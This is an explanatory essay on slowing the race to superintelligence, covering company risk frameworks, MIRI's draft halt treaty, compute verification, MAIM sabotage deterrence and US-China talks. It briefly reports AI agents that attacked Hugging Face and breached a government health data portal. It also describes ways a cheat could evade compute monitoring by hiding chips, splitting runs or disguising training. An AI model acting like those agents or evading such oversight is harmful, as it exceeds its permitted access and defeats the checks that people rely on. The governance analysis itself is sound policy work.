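Companies write their own risk reports, so a developer could use them to mislead the authorities. thezvi supports compulsory reports, but he doubts that anyone could design one that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google if they decided to. California's law has a similar weakness. It punishes a company for breaking the framework it wrote, so a self-interested developer is safest publishing a vague one.

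The speed limit would lead to disputes over what counts as safety work, which would be exempt from the waiting period, because a technique that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too. The programmer at Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capability during its 14-day wait. He also notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the day it starts, so outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay.

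Enforcement takes people who understand the technology, and most of them work for the companies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six evaluators can't audit a frontier developer, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. An agency inspecting five or six developers, each producing new models every few weeks, would need many more evaluators. California has the first real experience of running such a law, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that its choices will affect how other governments regulate AI.

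Courts are also slow compared with AI companies. A fine that arrives two years after the violation may come long after the race is over, so the power to block a model in advance matters more than the size of the fine. But an official who can block a model can also block one for bad reasons. Amodei wants a clearly defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, though he would still rather trust the government with them than the companies.

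Finally, a law binds only the companies within its jurisdiction. The EU's rules apply to models that a developer offers in Europe, so a company can avoid them by not releasing a model there, as Meta did in 2024. Avoiding them is even easier when a company uses a model only in its own laboratory to build the next one. Californian and American laws can cover those internal models, but only inside the United States.

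The White House accord covers six companies and has no penalties. Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He is right if the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, and the same reasoning applies to a foreign developer that American law can't reach. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up. Amodei's answer is to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which would lengthen the American lead and give companies more time to be careful. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, and that Washington therefore has to negotiate with Beijing.

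## Agreements between states, verification and deterrence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but no other country did, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These are rough figures from late 2025, and nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence.

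### How a government differs from a company

A government that cares about its citizens has one reason to be more careful than a company that considers only its own staff, because it counts far more of the harm. Even so, a US government concerned only with Americans would count only about 4% of the people at risk.

But a government may also fear defeat much more than a company does. A company that loses the race can merge with the winner or move into another business, and its engineers will soon find new jobs. A country can't leave the contest, and its leaders may expect a rival with superintelligence to disarm it or dictate its policies. In the stag hunt, the worse defeat would be for each side, the more it must trust the other before it will pause. Governments are therefore likely to want better proof that a rival has paused than companies would.

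States are better able than companies to verify agreements, because they have intelligence agencies, border controls and the power to search buildings. Unlike companies, they can also threaten to destroy a rival's project.

### A halt by treaty

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. In September 2025 its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, whoever built it. They propose making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 outside international monitoring. If a country defied the ban, they say, other countries should be willing to destroy its data centre, with an airstrike if necessary, even if that country threatened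 nuclear retaliation.

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, turned the idea into a draft treaty two months later. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so nobody could train another like it, but people could keep using existing models.

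Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (worth about $500,000 in 2025). If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. They could reach 10²² in a week, so the limit wouldn't stop people from secretly training small models.

The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third every year. If that continued for four years, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. The ban would not cover narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

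Violators would first face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could disrupt the project by other means. The restrictions would last until alignment research had a record of solving its problems over several years, which might take decades.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, end the American lead, hurt investors and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments new powers to watch researchers, but Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse for freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and suggest that states begin with openness about their AI projects and add limits later. An earlier draft treaty, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute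 cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

### A conditional or temporary slowdown

Other proposals are less restrictive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the drafts and recommends a conditional treaty, under which developers could train large models as long as they passed international audits. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause projects with unacceptable risk. A third option is to slow everyone for a fixed time, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

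| | Halt | Conditional treaty | Temporary slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Training above a low computing limit | Continuing after a failed audit | Advancing faster than an agreed rate |
| What inspectors measure | Chips and calculations | How dangerous a model is | Either |
| When it ends | When alignment research is good enough, perhaps after decades | For each model, when it passes | On an agreed date |

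A halt is the easiest of the three to check, because two hostile governments can agree on a count of calculations more easily than on whether a model is dangerous. It would also sacrifice the most. On Bostrom's assumption that about 2.5% of people die each year, about 40% of those now alive would die during a twenty-year halt. A founder who hopes that AI will cure ageing would give those deaths great weight.

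Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the limit has to come early. If a system could do catastrophic harm just by running, the treaty's members would have to police every data centre that might run it. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be enough.

A fixed end date also weakens the incentive to comply. In the RAND model, countries hold back because cheating would bring retaliation in later rounds. If both sides know the race will restart in January, cheating in December carries almost no penalty, and each has a reason to stockpile chips and ideas before then. An agreement that continues until both sides choose to end it avoids this problem.

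### How inspectors would check

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet government went on to employ tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Nuclear arms control worked better, partly because governments could use satellites to count missile silos, which are much harder to hide than computer chips.

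Verification would begin with the specialised chips used for frontier training, which needs thousands of them. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its buyer, which would detect smuggling and unexplained gaps in the records. This would miss chips already sold, so governments would have to find those through sales records, intelligence and compulsory reporting. A country could still hide part of its stock before it was counted or make chips in an undeclared factory.

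New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, California's threshold, would take about 3,200 H100s a full year. These chips would cost roughly $100 million, which many governments could afford.

The next step is to find and monitor the data centres. The largest would be very hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city and their cooling equipment is visible to satellites. But 3,200 chips need only about 4 or 5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might also use. A cheat could also divide the work among several small sites, though the slow connections between them would make training less efficient. Inspectors would therefore need the right to visit suspicious buildings at short notice.

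Inspectors at a declared site would also have to learn what the chips are doing. Training a model and running one for customers produce different patterns of activity, and inspectors could rerun part of a declared training job to see whether the results match. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors on site and hope to replace some of them with tamper-resistant monitors built into the chips. These monitors are at an early stage of development, and an owner could refuse to install the software they need. A cheat could also disguise training as ordinary use or split a forbidden run into smaller ones. Training and use are already becoming harder to tell apart, because models can learn from answers they produce while running.

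Finally, inspectors can talk to researchers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview many of them and reward anyone who reported a secret project. A whistleblower can reveal a new training method that satellites would not detect. But a state can keep its researchers in closed sites or threaten their families. Interviews and rewards will also become less effective as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

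Several methods together work better than any one of them. If each of the four had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, and the chances were independent, at least one would expose it 87% of the time. The true figure would be lower because a state careful enough to fool one method would probably plan for the others.

Verification also can't stop a country that openly abandons the treaty. A country that seized a monitored site with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but they judged that governments would be less likely to accept a treaty that required it.

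### The sprint at the end

Successful monitoring calms the early stages of a race but can make the end more dangerous, because a side that sees its rival about to deploy may launch an unsafe system first. Tan calls this "breakout" instability.

Under the earlier formula, an inspection report can change a side's decision from waiting to deploying. With a prize of 5, I = 1, p = 10% and D = 100, deploying now is better than waiting only if the rival has more than a 65% chance of deploying in the meantime. If each side has no information about the other and guesses 50%, both wait. If inspectors then report that one side is nearly ready, the other raises its estimate to 90% and deploys, although its system is no safer than the day before.

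Tan proposes combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In this example, if the loser is sure to get 40% of the prize, deploying first isn't worthwhile for a prize below 5.6, even when the rival is certain to deploy, so the sprint doesn't happen. This is more relevant to a slowdown, which lets both sides approach the threshold together, than to a halt that keeps both well short of it.

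### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that seemed close to dominating the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a power supply or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre.

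Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in this position, because big data centres are easy to find and damage. They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack, putting data centres far from cities and eventually allowing inspections.

MAIM can give a country a reason to pause while its rival builds, which fear of death alone can't do in a race. In the two-by-two game with V = 10, D = 90 and p = 5%, a country that pauses while its rival builds can expect −14, and one that builds too can expect −4.5. If the pausing country could disable the rival's project with probability q, its expected payoff would be −14(1 − q), which is better than building once q is above about 68%, leaving aside the risk of war. MAIM also works on leaders who don't believe in extinction risk, since they need only fear that their rival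 will win.

It is doubtful that any country has a 68% chance, because it has to notice the danger in time. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argued in 2025 that MAIM needs clearer warning lines and that countries would have to draw them earlier. A better algorithm may make a project decisive, and satellite photographs would not show it. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service might well miss something similar.

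Sabotage could also start a war. A government whose data centre has just exploded can't be sure that the attacks will stop there, and it may have nuclear weapons. Even a successful strike may only postpone the problem. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger programme in secret.

The threat works only if the other side believes it. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an attack that everybody can see, whereas under MAIM it must strike first, on incomplete evidence, against a project that its owner will call harmless. A leader may reasonably doubt that a rival would risk so much, and a company's executives may doubt it more. Supporters can answer that a threat needn't be certain to deter, especially when secret sabotage is so much less risky than bombing. But if the sabotage looks like an ordinary fault, it gives nobody a reason to stop.

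### Where diplomacy stands

In his September essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China and continued limits on the chips it can buy. Beijing paid more attention to the limits. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump also rejected it, describing efforts to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

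After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments nevertheless announced regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the initiative the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose.

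In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He thinks an AI agent breaking into another country's computers is a likely trigger for using the channel. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. The channel could stop one government from mistaking such an accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it how close the other was to superintelligence.

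On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

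Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent gave the American account afterwards, saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement resembles one between Xi and President Biden in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement restricts what AI companies may train. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

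Before the UN General Assembly in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China endorsed them, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Trump told the assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to be an "honest broker", but critics complained that he hadn't joined the European initiative, according to Hughes's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

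On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a tipping point. Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November of that year. It would commit them to keep AI under human control, make developers open about risks, let independent experts check safeguards and keep AI out of the hands of bad actors, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. So far these are principles, with no limit on computing power and no penalties. Burnham also said that waiting for the summit would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

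Burnham's warning rests on a judgement by Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, but isn't certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American equivalent, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain can therefore help write standards and test models, but can't make the two leading countries, America and China, accept a limit. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel quoted by VOA that September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to agree to a freeze.

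### Would somebody else still build it?

According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thinks superintelligence would arrive without him. A working halt would remove that reason. In the race models, k, the chance that a rival deploys if this developer doesn't, would fall close to zero, and the developer would again be in the position of a lone builder. A founder who valued success at ten extra years of life would then have his own reason to refuse any risk above 20%. At lower risks he would still want to build, and only the law and inspectors would stop him.

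A conditional treaty would change less. Rivals would still build, but each developer would know its rivals had to pass the same audits, so it would have less reason to think it must finish first to protect the world from a careless competitor. That weakens Tan's saviour premium, provided the developer trusts the auditors.

Under MAIM, sabotage would damage only the project that had pulled ahead, so, like Tan's deposit, the damage wouldn't cancel out. A company whose data centres might become targets would find insurance and investors harder to get. But its government might respond by guarding the project or taking it over, and people who fear defeat more than losing money would then decide whether to race.

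None of these arrangements exists yet. An American chief executive who stops today can expect American and Chinese rivals to continue, and a Chinese one can expect the Americans to. The incident channel would not change these expectations. Joint inspections of even a few data centres would begin to change them, because each side could see whether the other had slowed down.
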